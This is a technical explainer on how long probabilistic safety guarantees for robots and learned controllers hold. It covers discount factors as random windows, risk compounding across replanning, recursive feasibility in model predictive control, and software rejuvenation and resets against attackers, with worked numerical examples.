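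| Year | Equal shares for 30 years | Halving every year | 1% divided by k(k + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 200 |
| 10 | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 102,400 | 1 in 11,000 |
| 30 | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 107 billion | 1 in 93,000 |
| 100 | None left | 1 in 10³² | 1 in about a million |

Even the gentler schedule is hard to meet. If the robot's risk per hour stays constant and it uses up its first-year share in 4,000 hours of work, it can work for only about nine hours in year 30. To keep working the same hours, it would have to become safer every year, but machines tend to become less reliable with age. Declining shares therefore suit a system whose owner can keep cutting its risk. For most others, a planned retirement date is more realistic.

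### The window inside a discount factor

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error to maximize its total reward. Many methods multiply a reward t steps in the future by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is just below 1, so that the total stays finite even if the task never ends. When engineers discount safety the same way, they also choose a time window, often without stating it.

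Li, Tang and Azizan (2026) show in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* that that window is a run of random length, which ends with probability 1 − γ after every step, whatever the system is doing. Their discounted safety value is exactly the probability that no violation happens before the run ends. If γ is 0.99, a run lasts 100 steps on average, counting the first, or 10 seconds at 10 steps a second. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) had already described the same equivalence between discounting and random ending for ordinary rewards.

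Half of these random runs end within 69 steps, so later failures get little weight. If a robot always crashes at step 500, 50 seconds into its work, the chance that a random run ends before the crash is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. The robot would satisfy a 99% discounted safety constraint even though it crashes every time.

Discounting can also make a safe system look dangerous. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a score in which reaching a known safe state after k steps, without a violation on the way, counts as γᵏ. With γ = 0.99 and 10 steps a second, a car that is certain to stop safely in 5 seconds scores only 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.6. Anyone who read this score as the probability of stopping safely would wrongly reject the car.

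If the discount factor γ is too low, the best plan may never reach the goal. In an example from *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026), each move around a loop costs 1, while the five moves to the goal cost 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. With γ at 0.9, looping forever has a total discounted cost of 10 and the route to the goal about 11.4, so the best plan is to stay in the loop. With γ at 0.95, looping costs 20 and the route about 13.1, so the best plan is to go to the goal. If the goal is a safe place to park, the robot would park only with the higher discount factor.

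Some engineers deliberately give the distant future little weight. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Discounted Probabilistic Constraints* (Yan, Goulart and Cannon, 2018) limits a discounted sum of violation probabilities over an infinite future. This ensures that the controller can always find a permitted plan, even when disturbances have no upper limit. But with a constant 0.1% chance of a violation at every step and a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted sum is only 0.1, while the expected number of violations grows without limit.

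*Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) converts a permitted rate of dangerous actions into a discounted limit by dividing the rate by 1 − γ. With γ at 0.99, a rate of 0.1 per step becomes a limit of 10. At 10 steps a second, this limit allows 3,600 dangerous actions an hour, so it should not be read as a total of ten over the robot's life.

Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that a discounted survival constraint limits an average over a random lifetime and does not guarantee safety at each moment. They add that a limit on the running total is more natural for quantities that accumulate, such as fuel use or total exposure.

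An engineer who wants the average run to last an eight-hour shift, at 10 steps a second, needs a discount factor γ of about 0.9999965, which makes training harder. Li and colleagues use discounting because each full update of their safety value then multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With γ at 0.99, halving the error takes at most 69 updates. For the eight-hour shift, that limit rises to about 200,000.

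### Experiments with different windows

Several recent experiments compare short and long windows, but they test learned controllers and predictors, which come without a proof, and their windows mostly last seconds or less. They are therefore better evidence about the trade-off than about how long a yearly certificate should run.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, trained a predictor to recognise when a humanoid robot was going to fall or be hit by a ball. Each training example covered what happened over a random number of future steps, and the predictor relied on its own current estimate for anything later. They varied the average number of steps and measured how often the predictor labelled a state safe when a failure followed.

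| Average steps seen | Simulation, balance | Simulation, balls | Real robot, balance | Real robot, balls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2% | 6.1% | 20.3% | 30.5% |
| 20 | 0.4% | 9.2% | 20.3% | 31.8% |
| 2 | 31.9% | 48.0% | 18.8% | 48.4% |
| 1 | 47.4% | 59.6% | 31.8% | 54.0% |

In simulation, windows of only one or two steps performed very badly. On the real robot, a two-step window did slightly better than a 100-step window for balance, but not for balls. Chen and colleagues suggest that noisy body sensors made the robot's own future state hard to predict, while motion capture tracked the balls along smooth paths. They conclude that the average window should match the usual time to failure. Very long windows added little. In simulation, capping windows at 50 steps instead of 200 barely changed the error for balance and raised it for balls from 6.2% to 7.5%.

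Ju and colleagues trained on flat ground, then tested with stronger pushes on both flat and uneven ground. An intermediate window of 25 steps, or half a second, gave the best compromise. With 50 steps, the predictor was harder to train and tended to be too cautious in unfamiliar conditions, so it interfered more with the robot's movements and sometimes caused more failures.

*Co2PO* (2026) tested look-aheads of 0, 3, 5 and 8 steps for teams of simulated agents. On four tasks with speed limits, the average safety cost was 19.34 with no look-ahead. All three longer look-aheads reduced it, and 8 steps gave the clearest improvement. With longer look-aheads, the agents stayed within the cost limit in five of seven environments instead of four. But 8 steps brought no further gain on the harder tasks, where agents had to reach several goals.

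The length of the window does not always matter. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested discount factors of 0.98, 0.99 and 0.995, which correspond to average windows of 50, 100 and 200 steps, on the standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. Over ten training runs for each, the number of safety violations did not differ significantly. This is probably because an unbalanced pole falls quickly, so even the shortest window was long enough to include the fall.

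## If the window is renewed at every step, what is guaranteed over a lifetime?

Suppose the maker of a warehouse robot can show, at every moment, that the robot has at least a 99% chance of getting through the next hour without hitting anyone. That guarantee holds for as long as the robot runs, but it allows a 1% risk in every hour. A robot that runs around the clock at that risk has less than an even chance of getting through three days without hitting anyone, and about one chance in 10³⁸ of getting through a year.

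A guarantee over a receding window limits the rate of failure but not the total risk over a lifetime. If the robot's chance of avoiding a collision over the next hour never drops below 99%, its average time to a first collision is at least 99 hours. Renewing the certificate more often does not change this, because the windows overlap. A certificate issued at 12:01 shares 59 minutes with one issued at noon, so it extends the period covered by only one minute.

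The robotics textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes that a limit on the risk at one step is not automatically a guarantee for all steps together, or for operation that repeats indefinitely. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a guarantee for a car's next n steps and chains these n-step blocks together with the union bound, so the bound on total risk grows in proportion to time.

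### Replanning and the risk already taken

Many controllers renew their window in normal operation. A controller using model predictive control (MPC) plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step, observes the system's new state and plans again. If each new plan only has to meet the same risk limit, the total risk over the system's lifetime can go far above that limit.

*Provably Safe Robot Navigation with Obstacle Uncertainty* (2017) gives an example in which a robot may follow only routes with at most a 30% chance of collision. It picks a route where most of the risk is at the first obstacle. Once past that obstacle, it has little risk left on its old route, so it switches to a new one that again carries almost 30%. It never follows a route above the limit, but its total chance of collision is close to 51%, because 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51.

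The remedy in that paper is to add the risk the robot has already run to the risk it still expects, and to keep the sum below the limit. The 30% still counts after the robot gets past the first obstacle. This rule is stricter than a limit on the average. Suppose a coin toss decides between a route with 1.5 times the permitted risk and a route with half of it. The average is exactly at the limit, but the rule forbids the riskier route. The resulting bound covers the whole run, however long it lasts, so a robot that never stops must keep the sum of all its risks within the same limit.

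### Carrying a mission's safety forward

Wang and Gros found that the chance of finishing a mission safely stays the same on average as the mission goes on. For example, suppose 1,000 robots each have a 99% chance in January of getting through the year without hitting anyone. By July, four have hit someone, 100 have a 95% chance of finishing the year without doing so, and 896 have a 99.9% chance. The expected number of robots that get through the year without hitting anyone is still about 990, with 95 from the first group of 100 and 895 from the other 896.

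This holds as long as the robots follow the plan their maker chose in January. Engineers usually want to replan, because the best plan for a long mission is too hard to compute in advance. Wang and Gros therefore limit how much safety each new plan may give up. At every step, the controller works out the chance of finishing the mission under the old plan, from the state the robot is now in. It may switch to a new plan only if the new plan's chance is at least γ times that figure, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer picks for each step. If the first plan has a chance S₀ of success and the mission has n steps, then

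P(no failure in the whole mission) ≥ S₀ × γ₁ × γ₂ × … × γₙ₋₁

The proof takes one replan at a time. In every state the robot might reach after the first step, the new plan keeps at least γ₁ times the old plan's chance. Averaging over those states gives a chance of at least γ₁ × S₀ for the whole mission. The second replan keeps at least γ₂ times that, so the bound becomes γ₁ × γ₂ × S₀, and so on for later replans.

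If S₀ is 0.999, every γ is 0.9999, and the run lasts 100 steps, there are 99 replans and the bound is 0.999 × 0.9999⁹⁹, or about 98.9%. The controller always has a permitted choice because it can keep the old plan. The rule also prevents the route change made by the robot that collided 51% of the time. Once that robot is past the first obstacle, its old route is almost sure to succeed, so a controller with γ close to 1 cannot switch to a route with a 70% chance of success.

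For an 11-step mission, Wang and Gros set S₀ to 0.98 and every γ to 0.99, which guarantees a success probability of at least 88.63%. In 100,000 simulated missions, 99.88% succeeded. The success rate was well above the guarantee because their method chooses plans that must work for every disturbance in a large sample, which leaves more margin than the bound requires.

Sampling also takes a lot of computation for long missions. The number of sampled disturbance sequences follows the same formula as in the method of Wu and colleagues, except that ε is the plan's permitted failure probability and the number of control settings replaces the number of coefficients. If the chance of a misleading sample is one in a million, the first plan of the 11-step mission needs about 2,500 sequences. The first plan of the 100-step example, with one control setting per step, needs about 228,000.

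The controller also has to estimate the old plan's chance at every step, and the proof assumes that this estimate is exact. With γ at 0.9999, the controller may give up only one part in 10,000 of that chance, and reducing the estimate's standard error to that size takes about 100,000 simulated runs.

### Why the mission needs an end date

For a robot with no retirement date, the chance of finishing the mission is the chance of never failing. Keeping γ at 0.9999 lowers the bound to 37% after 10,000 steps, or 17 minutes at ten steps a second. The designer could set γ to 1, or move it towards 1 fast enough that the product of its values doesn't shrink to zero. But S₀ would still have to be the chance of surviving forever, which is zero for a robot whose hazard never falls.

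The designer could instead run one mission after another. When a mission ends, its plan has run out, so the controller has nothing to compare the next plan with. It needs a new S₀ from the robot's current state, and a robot with worn brakes may have no plan that reaches 0.999. Even if every mission starts well, the risk of failure compounds across missions as it does across any other windows. Fifty missions in a row at 98.9% each give about a 58% chance of no failure.

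Wang and Gros use a shrinking window throughout, so their bound covers one mission with a fixed end. They leave a receding window shorter than the mission to later work.

### Checking the next window from the present moment

Wang, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificate for Long-term Safety*, take up the receding window. (Like their 2024 paper, this one calls that window "fixed".) They treat the chance of a safe window as a quantity to control, much as a thermostat controls temperature. Let p be the chance that the system stays safe for the whole of the next window, starting from its present state. To keep p near a target of 1 − ε, the controller may choose only actions that satisfy

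expected rate of change of p ≥ −a × (p − (1 − ε))

where a is a positive number that the designer picks. In their simulations ε is 0.1 and a is 1. When p is 0.95, the controller may let it fall by up to 0.05 per unit of time on average. When p is 0.9, it may not let p fall at all, and when p is 0.8, it must make p rise by at least 0.1 per unit of time.

The controller checks this condition only at the present moment. The check requires the value of p at the current state and how p changes nearby, and an engineer can compute both in advance. The condition is linear in the control, so a computer can find a permitted action quickly. The proof uses the average of p over all possible runs. If that average fell to 0.9, the condition would stop it from falling further.

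The theorem assumes that the engineer knows the equations of motion, that these do not change over time, and that the controller observes the state exactly. It also assumes that the disturbance is continuous Gaussian noise and that p varies smoothly with the state. Finally, p must start above the target, and at every later moment some action must satisfy the condition. This last assumption fails wherever the controls have no influence on p, as in the test where the controls stop working at 1.5.

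In the main simulation, the state drifts upwards under strong noise, and the system fails if the state drops below 1. The ordinary controller pushes it down towards failure. The window is 10 units of time, or 100 steps. To test the condition itself, Wang and colleagues made the controller take the riskiest allowed action at every step. The average of p over 50 runs stayed close to 0.9. It fell under three rival methods, which limit risk only over the next instant or the next step. Of these, a method that controls only the average motion did worst, and one that limits the average of the worst outcomes did best. The new method also kept the system safe most often when the safety condition overrode the ordinary controller only if necessary.

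In their longer follow-up, Wang and colleagues replaced the ordinary controller with a small neural network. The safety method could use the network's outputs but not its formula. The rival methods could not handle this case, while the new method prevented the unsafe behaviour that the network produced by itself.

The bound applies to any single window, whenever it starts, but it does not cover two windows together. The theorem also requires the condition to hold at all times, and a run that has just left the safe region cannot meet it, because p is zero outside that region and no action can make it start to rise. If the argument follows each run only up to its first failure, it shows that the average of p among the runs that have not yet failed stays at 90% or more.

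If p describes the controller actually in use, the chance of failure in each window, given survival so far, is at most 10%. The guaranteed chance of no failure is then about 35% after ten windows and 0.5% after fifty. Engineers often compute p for the ordinary controller instead, because they can do this in advance. The 90% is then the average chance that the robot would stay safe for one window if it went back to its ordinary controller now.

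Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance*, extend the method to a car that does not know how slippery the road is. The car keeps a probability distribution over the road's friction and updates it with each measurement. Its p is the chance of staying in lane for the next T steps, averaged over that distribution. Time now moves in steps, and the simplest form of the condition becomes

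expected p at the next step ≥ (1 − a) × p now + a × (1 − ε)

with a between 0 and 1 when the step counts as one unit of time. The expected next value must be at least a weighted average of the present value and the target. If the average of p over all runs starts above 90%, it therefore never drops below 90%. This is again an average for each window, at every step.

Wang and colleagues tested the method in 30 simulated drives on icy roads, with a safety target of 90%. Two rival MPC controllers kept the car in its lane when they planned 20 steps ahead but failed with 10. The new controller stayed above the target with either number of steps, because p already covers the longer period. Thirty drives are too few to test such a target well, since a controller that was safe only 80% of the time would still have about a one in eight chance of completing at least 27 of them safely. A wider test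 ran 20 drives in each workable combination of road, starting estimate, measurement noise and permitted lane error. The method consistently reached the target, at about the same average speed as the other methods.

Because p is an average over the car's belief, it is wrong when that belief is wrong. In another test, the user told the car that an icy road was dry. Three language models turned the user's instructions into settings, and their starting estimates of the friction were 0.82 to 0.90, when the true value was between 0.3 and 0.4. Measurements brought the estimate down to about 0.35, and between 94% and 100% of the drives stayed safe. Until the estimate came down, p was calculated for a drier road than the real one.

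### When no renewal can be found

Suppose a controller has a safe plan for steps 1 to 10. After step 1 it needs a plan for steps 2 to 11, but the old plan doesn't cover step 11, and there may be no safe plan that does. The car that checks only two seconds ahead passes every check until it reaches one that it fails however hard it brakes.

Engineers call a planner recursively feasible if having a permitted plan now ensures that it will have one at every later step. They usually achieve this by requiring each plan to end in a set of states where the system can stay. After carrying out the first step of a plan, the planner can keep the rest and add one more step inside that set, so it has a permitted plan even if it finds nothing better.

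*Safe and Performant Deployment of Autonomous Systems via Model Predictive Control* (2025) computes in advance the states from which the system can stay safe, and requires every plan to end in one of them. This rules out as few plans as possible. The guarantee lasts for all time, but only if there are no disturbances, because a random push could carry the system to a state from which the old plan no longer works.

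*Model Predictive Control with High-Probability Safety Guarantee for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (Liu, Ma and Chen, 2025) allows pushes of any size. Its controller plans for an imaginary copy of the system that receives the same commands but feels no pushes. Every plan keeps the copy a set distance inside the safe range and ends in a set where the copy can stay. Because the copy never feels a push, no push can invalidate the old plan. The distance is large enough to guarantee, with a stated probability such as 99.99%, that the real system stays within that distance of its copy for the whole of one mission with a fixed end.

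Other moving things cause a similar difficulty. A robot among pedestrians must predict where they will go. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, uses past prediction errors to draw a region around each prediction that is large enough to contain a chosen share of outcomes. When new predictions arrive mid-mission, the regions change, and the old plan may run through one of them. Stamouli, Lindemann and Pappas (2024), in *Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees*, point out that this could leave earlier methods with no permitted plan. Their controller has to respect only the least restrictive of the regions computed so far. Its window shrinks as the mission proceeds, and the guarantee ends with the mission.

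*Conformal Prediction-Based MPC for Stochastic Linear Systems* (2025) also guarantees safety up to a fixed end time, but its planning window has a constant length and eventually extends past that time. The paper suggests computing the margins for steps beyond the end time, stopping the replanning early, or shrinking the window as the end time approaches.

A controller can always have a permitted plan without being safe forever. *Closed-loop analysis of linear stochastic MPC with risk-averse constraints* (2026) proves that a controller with a permitted plan at the start has one at all later times, for any distribution of the noise. The controller's limits apply to the risk at each step, so the total risk keeps growing.

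The discounted constraint of Yan and colleagues always leaves the controller a permitted plan. It needs only the mean and variance of the disturbances because it relies on Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity can fall far from its mean. A discounted risk budget lasts forever because it refills. Suppose the budget is 0.1, the discount factor is 0.99 and the controller uses 0.001 at the first step. That leaves 0.099, but all future risk is now one step closer and is discounted by one step less. Dividing by 0.99 to account for this brings the budget back to 0.1, so the controller can use 0.001 at every step indefinitely.

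*Safe Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (Brüdigam, Jacumet and colleagues, 2022) instead pairs an efficient planner that accepts some risk with a cautious backup controller. The backup keeps the system inside a robust invariant set as long as disturbances stay within an assumed range. Before each step, the system checks whether the planner's next move would keep it inside that set even under the worst disturbance. If so, it makes the move. If not, or if the planner finds no plan, the backup takes over for that step.

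In the aisle example with pushes of at most 1 and a safe limit of 2, the halving rule can serve as the backup. Suppose the efficient planner is designed to keep the robot to the right so that people can pass. If it proposes a move that would bring the robot to 0.9 before the push, the worst push would take it to 1.9, which is within the limit, so the robot makes the move. If it proposes 1.2, the worst push would take the robot to 2.2, so the backup steers it towards the centre instead.

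The amount of risk the planner accepts does not affect safety, because the check before each step does not depend on the planner's probabilities. The guarantee holds for all time. Its proof covers linear systems and, like any other lifetime guarantee based on a robust invariant set, requires a limit that disturbances are certain never to exceed.

| Method | What it limits | How long the bound lasts |
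|---|---|---|
| *Closed-loop analysis of linear stochastic MPC with risk-averse constraints* | Risk at each step | All time, but only step by step |
| *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* | Risk over the next n steps | One window; the total grows with time |
| Wang and colleagues, 2021 method and its extensions | Average chance of a safe window | One window, starting at any moment |
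| Wang and Gros | Chance of a safe mission | One mission |
| Liu and colleagues | Chance of a safe mission | One mission |
| Stamouli and colleagues | Chance of a safe mission | One mission |
| *Conformal Prediction-Based MPC for Stochastic Linear Systems* | Chance of a safe mission | One mission |
| *Provably Safe Robot Navigation with Obstacle Uncertainty* | Risk already taken plus risk expected | The whole run, if its total risk is finite |
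| Yan and colleagues | Discounted sum of violation risks | All time, but later risks count for little |
| *Safe and Performant Deployment of Autonomous Systems via Model Predictive Control* | Any violation | All time, without disturbances |
| Brüdigam and colleagues | Any violation | All time, with limited disturbances |

A method that needs an end date can still cover a very long lifetime if the system corrects its own errors. In the method of Liu and colleagues, a longer mission needs a wider margin between the imaginary copy and the edge of the safe range. If the gap between the real system and its copy shrinks by a fixed factor at each step when no pushes act, the margin grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the mission's length. At 99.99% safety and ten steps a second, a thirty-year mission then needs a margin about 40% wider than a 100-second mission does. If the system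 neither corrects errors nor amplifies them, the margin must be about 3,000 times wider, and if it amplifies them, the margin grows exponentially with the mission's length. The 40% figure assumes that very large pushes stay as rare as they are under a Gaussian distribution, and that the robot's steering works as well in year 30 as on the first day.

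## Does returning to a verified state restart the clock?

A robot's steering and software may work differently in year 30 than on the first day. Its owner can try to undo these changes by regularly returning the robot to a verified state, meaning a state or software copy that an engineer has already shown to meet the certificate's starting conditions. If the reset restores everything the robot's risk depends on, the argument that covered the first window also covers the next, so the owner doesn't need a new argument every year.

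### Restarting software before it fails

A long-running program can get worse even though its code stays the same. It may fail to release memory it no longer needs, or add a tiny rounding error to the same total thousands of times a day. Engineers call this software ageing. Dohi, Goševa-Popstojanova and Trivedi report in *Analysis of Software Cost Models with Rejuvenation* that accumulated errors of this kind in the Patriot missile system's software led to a failure that killed people.

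The remedy is to stop the program on purpose, clean up its internal state and restart it. Huang, Kintala and colleagues (1995) named this practice in *Software rejuvenation* and described its use at AT&T, for example in a system that collected billing data. For a server meant to run forever, they proposed a restart when it is least busy. A long calculation can restart from a checkpoint, a saved copy of its earlier state, which makes it more likely to finish.

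The regular power shutdowns that the FAA ordered for the Boeing 787 worked the same way. Each one reset the counter to zero but did not remove the fault. Dohi and colleagues say that software rejuvenation in general clears the errors a fault has caused but leaves the fault in place.

### Resets against an attacker

An attacker who takes over a robot's software can also falsify the signs that would reveal the attack. Romagnoli, Krogh and Sinopoli (2018), in *Design of Software Rejuvenation for CPS Security Using Invariant Sets*, therefore reload the software on a timer, whether or not anything looks wrong. When the only concern is software ageing, an engineer can set the timer by how long the software usually runs before it fails, but with an attacker the timer depends on how long the robot can stay safe under the attacker's control.

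Machines cannot move instantly, so hostile software needs time to push them out of a safe range. Suppose the robot in the aisle has a safe range from −2 to 2, and no command can move it sideways faster than 0.5 units per second. If it starts within 0.5 of the centre line, hostile software needs at least 3 seconds to push it out. If reloading the software takes 1 second, the robot can work for 2 seconds, reload, steer back to within 0.5 of the centre and begin again, so the attacker never has enough time.

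The cycle of Romagnoli, Krogh and Sinopoli has three phases:

1. **Mission control.** The machine does its work and communicates with the outside world, so an attacker can get in. A timer in protected hardware ends this phase.
2. **Software refresh.** The protected hardware cuts off communication and reloads a trusted copy of the software. The machine may still be acting on the attacker's commands.
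3. **Safety control.** With communication still off, a simple controller steers the machine back into an inner safe set, if it has left it. The hardware then restarts the timer and the communication.

They prove that the machine stays in its safe set for all time under three conditions:

1. The machine starts in the safe set.
2. From any state in the safe set, the safety controller can bring the machine into the inner set within a bounded time, without leaving the safe set on the way.
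3. For some period longer than the refresh, no command available to an attacker can take the machine from the inner set out of the safe set. Mission control and the refresh must together fit into this period.

Each mission starts in the inner set. The third condition guarantees that the machine is still in the safe set when the refresh ends, and the second guarantees that it then returns to the inner set. The same argument applies to every later cycle, and since it involves no failure probability, there is none to accumulate over repeated cycles.

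Robust invariant sets rest on the same reasoning, but here an attacker's commands replace random disturbances. Protected hardware can enforce a limit on those commands, which it cannot do for outside disturbances.

Romagnoli, Krogh and Sinopoli tested the method on a simulated quadrotor, a small aircraft with four propellers, that had to hover in one place. The period of uncertain control could last 0.37 seconds, including 0.1 seconds for the refresh, which left 0.27 seconds for each stretch of mission control. Even this short period required the hardware to cap the torque for tilting the aircraft at 0.0033 newton metres during mission control, compared with 0.05 during safety control. The inner set also had to be small, reaching only a tenth as far from the hovering point as the safe set. The aircraft stayed in its safe set in every test, including one in which a simulated attacker switched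 off all the propellers.

*Software Rejuvenation for Secure Tracking Control* (Romagnoli, Krogh and colleagues, 2018) found a shorter period of 0.18 seconds, with a refresh of 0.03 seconds, for a simulated quadrotor following a path.

The three conditions guarantee safety only for a machine that behaves as its model predicts. The 2018 analysis of hovering also assumes that nothing disturbs the aircraft and that the controller measures its state exactly. Later work by the same group allows for disturbances and measurement errors within known limits.

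### Tests on real machines

Abdi, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems*, had already tested a similar cycle on a real two-rotor helicopter model mounted on a bench. After every restart, their controller calculates how long the system can safely run before the next one if an attacker takes full control immediately. This time was never more than 1.23 seconds for the helicopter, but it was up to 6,235 seconds (about an hour and three quarters) for a simulated warehouse heating and cooling system, because a room changes temperature slowly.

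The researchers attacked the helicopter by stopping its controller, by falsifying its sensor readings, and by turning off its rotors right after each restart. The helicopter never hit the surface below, but during the rotor attack it spent most of its time restarting and recovering and made no progress along its path. The researchers calculated that even without an attack, restarts leave the helicopter's main controller running only 64.3% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the warehouse's.

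A reset can cause an accident. In *YOLO*, Arroyo, Ziad and colleagues (2019) restarted the flight controller of a real quadcopter in the air. A full reboot took about 1.5 seconds, and the aircraft crashed very often. They then restored a copy of the controller's memory saved just after startup, which took 3 milliseconds. With more than a second between these resets, the aircraft flew about as steadily as without them, but at shorter intervals it began to oscillate. A petrol engine running without load tolerated resets of its control unit as often as every 125 milliseconds. These experiments measured how well machines tolerate frequent resets, not whether the resets defeat every attack.

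In *Runtime System Support for CPS Software Rejuvenation*, Romagnoli, Krogh and colleagues (2023) ran real autopilot software against a simulated quadrotor because the pandemic had restricted access to the laboratory. Restoring the software took only about 15 milliseconds, but it also restored an old estimate of the aircraft's position. After each reset, the autopilot therefore needed 3 seconds of safety control to measure its position again. Each stretch of mission control lasted 0.3 seconds, about 9% of the cycle.

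To keep the old estimate from becoming too outdated, the system saved a new copy of its software and data in every cycle, while communication was off. Calling a copy "verified" therefore assumes that every earlier copy was clean, because corruption in one copy would pass to all later ones.

### When every cycle carries some risk

Most resets limit the risk in each cycle but don't eliminate it. If every cycle starts from the same state under the same conditions and fails with probability p, the risk compounds as it does across any other windows, and the chance of surviving n cycles is (1 − p)ⁿ.

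If a robot restarts every night and has a 0.01% chance of hitting someone each day, it has a 96% chance of going a year without a collision and a 33% chance of going thirty years without one. The restarts keep the daily risk from rising as the robot ages, but they do not lower it below 0.01%.

Restarting can even make matters worse. Let P(t) be the probability that an attacker has damaged a system by time t if it never restarts. If it restarts at intervals of length δ and has completed k of them, the probability of damage becomes

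1 − (1 − P(δ))ᵏ × (1 − P(t − kδ))

Only the first δ seconds of the original risk appear in this formula, because the system never gets older than that. Abdi and colleagues give an example in which attacks are most likely to succeed about 30 seconds after a start and again at about 350 seconds. A system that runs without interruption gets past the first peak and is then fairly safe for several minutes, while one that restarts every 20 seconds repeatedly goes through the beginning of that peak. If the two peaks carry equal weight, the restarted system has about a 79% chance of damage within 300 seconds, compared with 50% for the uninterrupted one. Restarting would also raise the risk for a machine whose failure rate is high at first and then levels off.

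### The best interval between resets

Resets help when the hazard grows with running time, but each reset carries its own risk. For example, a program may fail to restart, or a robot may be moving when its controller goes down. The best interval between resets balances the two risks.

Suppose the hazard t hours after a reset is a × t, and each reset causes a failure with probability r. Over a cycle of τ hours, ageing adds a risk of aτ²/2 and the reset adds r. Dividing by τ gives the average risk per hour:

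aτ/2 + r/τ

A longer interval raises the first term and lowers the second. The sum is lowest where the two are equal, at

τ = √(2r/a)

Suppose a is 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour², so the hazard after 100 hours is 2 in a million per hour, and r is 1 in 10,000. The best interval is then 100 hours, and the average risk is 2 in a million per hour.

| Hours between resets | Chance of no failure in one year | In thirty years |
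|---|---|---|
| 10 | 92% | 7% |
| 50 | 98% | 52% |
| 100 | 98% | 59% |
| 200 | 98% | 52% |
| 1,000 | 92% | 7% |
| No resets | 46% | Practically zero |

The reset interval does not have to be exact. Resetting twice or half as often as the formula recommends raises the average risk by only 25%. An engineer who overestimates the speed of ageing fourfold would reset every 50 hours instead of every 100, and would raise the average risk by the same 25%.

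The lowest possible average risk is √(2ar), so a safer reset lowers it. If r falls a hundredfold, to one in a million, the best interval shrinks to 10 hours, the average risk falls tenfold, and the chance of thirty years without a failure rises from 59% to about 95%. This is one reason to work on resets that take 3 milliseconds instead of 1.5 seconds.

The formula applies only to a hazard that rises linearly. If the hazard is constant, a reset gains nothing and adds r, so the owner should never reset. The 787's counter had no risk of overflow until day 248, when overflow became almost certain. For such a fault, the best reset interval is the longest one that stays comfortably below the limit.

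Dohi and colleagues treat a more general case, in which software starts in a robust state and at some random time slips into a vulnerable one. They look for how long to wait in the vulnerable state before restarting, so as to minimize the long-run cost of restarts and of repairs after failures. A finite, nonzero wait can be best only if the failure rate rises over time. If the rate is constant or falling, the lowest-cost policy is to restart either as soon as the software becomes vulnerable or never.

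That policy requires someone to notice when the software becomes vulnerable. According to *Adaptive Detection of Software Aging under Workload Shift* (2025), engineers look for ageing by monitoring indicators such as free memory, file table size and response time. *Self-Healing by design* (2026), a proposal for systems that recover from cyberattacks by themselves, suggests resetting more often when there are signs of higher risk that do not call for immediate action. Under the square-root formula, the interval should halve if the hazard grows four times as fast.

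### Proof tests and equipment that is "as good as new"

Industrial safety engineers face a similar problem with equipment that stands idle until an emergency. A warehouse robot may drive for months without using its emergency brake, and if the brake fails during that time, nobody will notice until it is needed. Engineers usually measure such a device by its probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that it fails when called on. To keep the pfd low, they regularly run proof tests to find hidden faults that need repair.

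Suppose hidden faults appear in the brake at a rate of 1% a year, and a technician tests it every January. The probability that the brake fails on demand is zero just after the test, rises to about 1% by the end of December, and averages 0.5%. In general, the average is the fault rate times half the interval between tests, so testing twice as often halves it.

This calculation assumes that every test finds every fault and that the brake is as good as new afterwards. Suppose instead that the technician tests the brake with no load on the robot. The test finds 90% of the faults, but it cannot show that the brake has become too weak to stop the robot with a full pallet. Such faults appear at a rate of 0.1% a year, and the annual tests never remove them. After ten years, the pfd is about 1% on the day the brake passes its test, the same as for a new brake after a year without any test.

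Monthly tests would cut the average contribution of the detectable faults from 0.45% to about 0.04%, but the brake would still have a 1% chance of being too weak for a full load. The test restarts the clock only for the faults it can find. The clock for the other faults has been running since the brake was new, and it will keep running until someone tests the brake with a full load or replaces it.

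A part that passes its test may still be worn. An owner who treated one of NIST's fuel pumps as new at the start of its fifth year would underestimate its risk for that year by a factor of about three.

Software comes closer to the ideal because a program's memory can be restored exactly. But Dohi and colleagues doubt that a repair after a crash always renews the software, so their second model adds a full restart after every repair.

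### What a reset cannot restore

Returning a system to a verified state does not undo earlier harm. If a robot certified to go a year without a collision hits someone in March, the guarantee has already failed, and a reset can only lower the chance of another collision. An attacker who has copied private data still has it after the software is clean again.

A reset also doesn't change the robot's surroundings. If the staff moved the shelving in March, restoring the January software brings back the January map and may erase corrections the robot has made since. An engineer can exclude such data from the reset, but then an attacker's changes to the data survive as well. Arroyo and colleagues faced this problem with flight paths. A path saved in the clean copy cannot change during the flight, while a path stored outside it needs separate protection, such as encryption with a key that changes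 at every reset.

Restoring a computer's memory does not restore its sensors and motors, as Li, Wang and Zhang point out in *Software Availability Protection in Cyber-Physical Systems*. If an attack has corrupted the settings of these devices, reconfiguring them can take several seconds, which made most control tasks miss their deadlines in tests on robots and drones. A full reboot of one wheeled robot took 87.3 seconds, but the robot would stray more than 0.4 metres from its path after a gap in control of only about 0.2 seconds.

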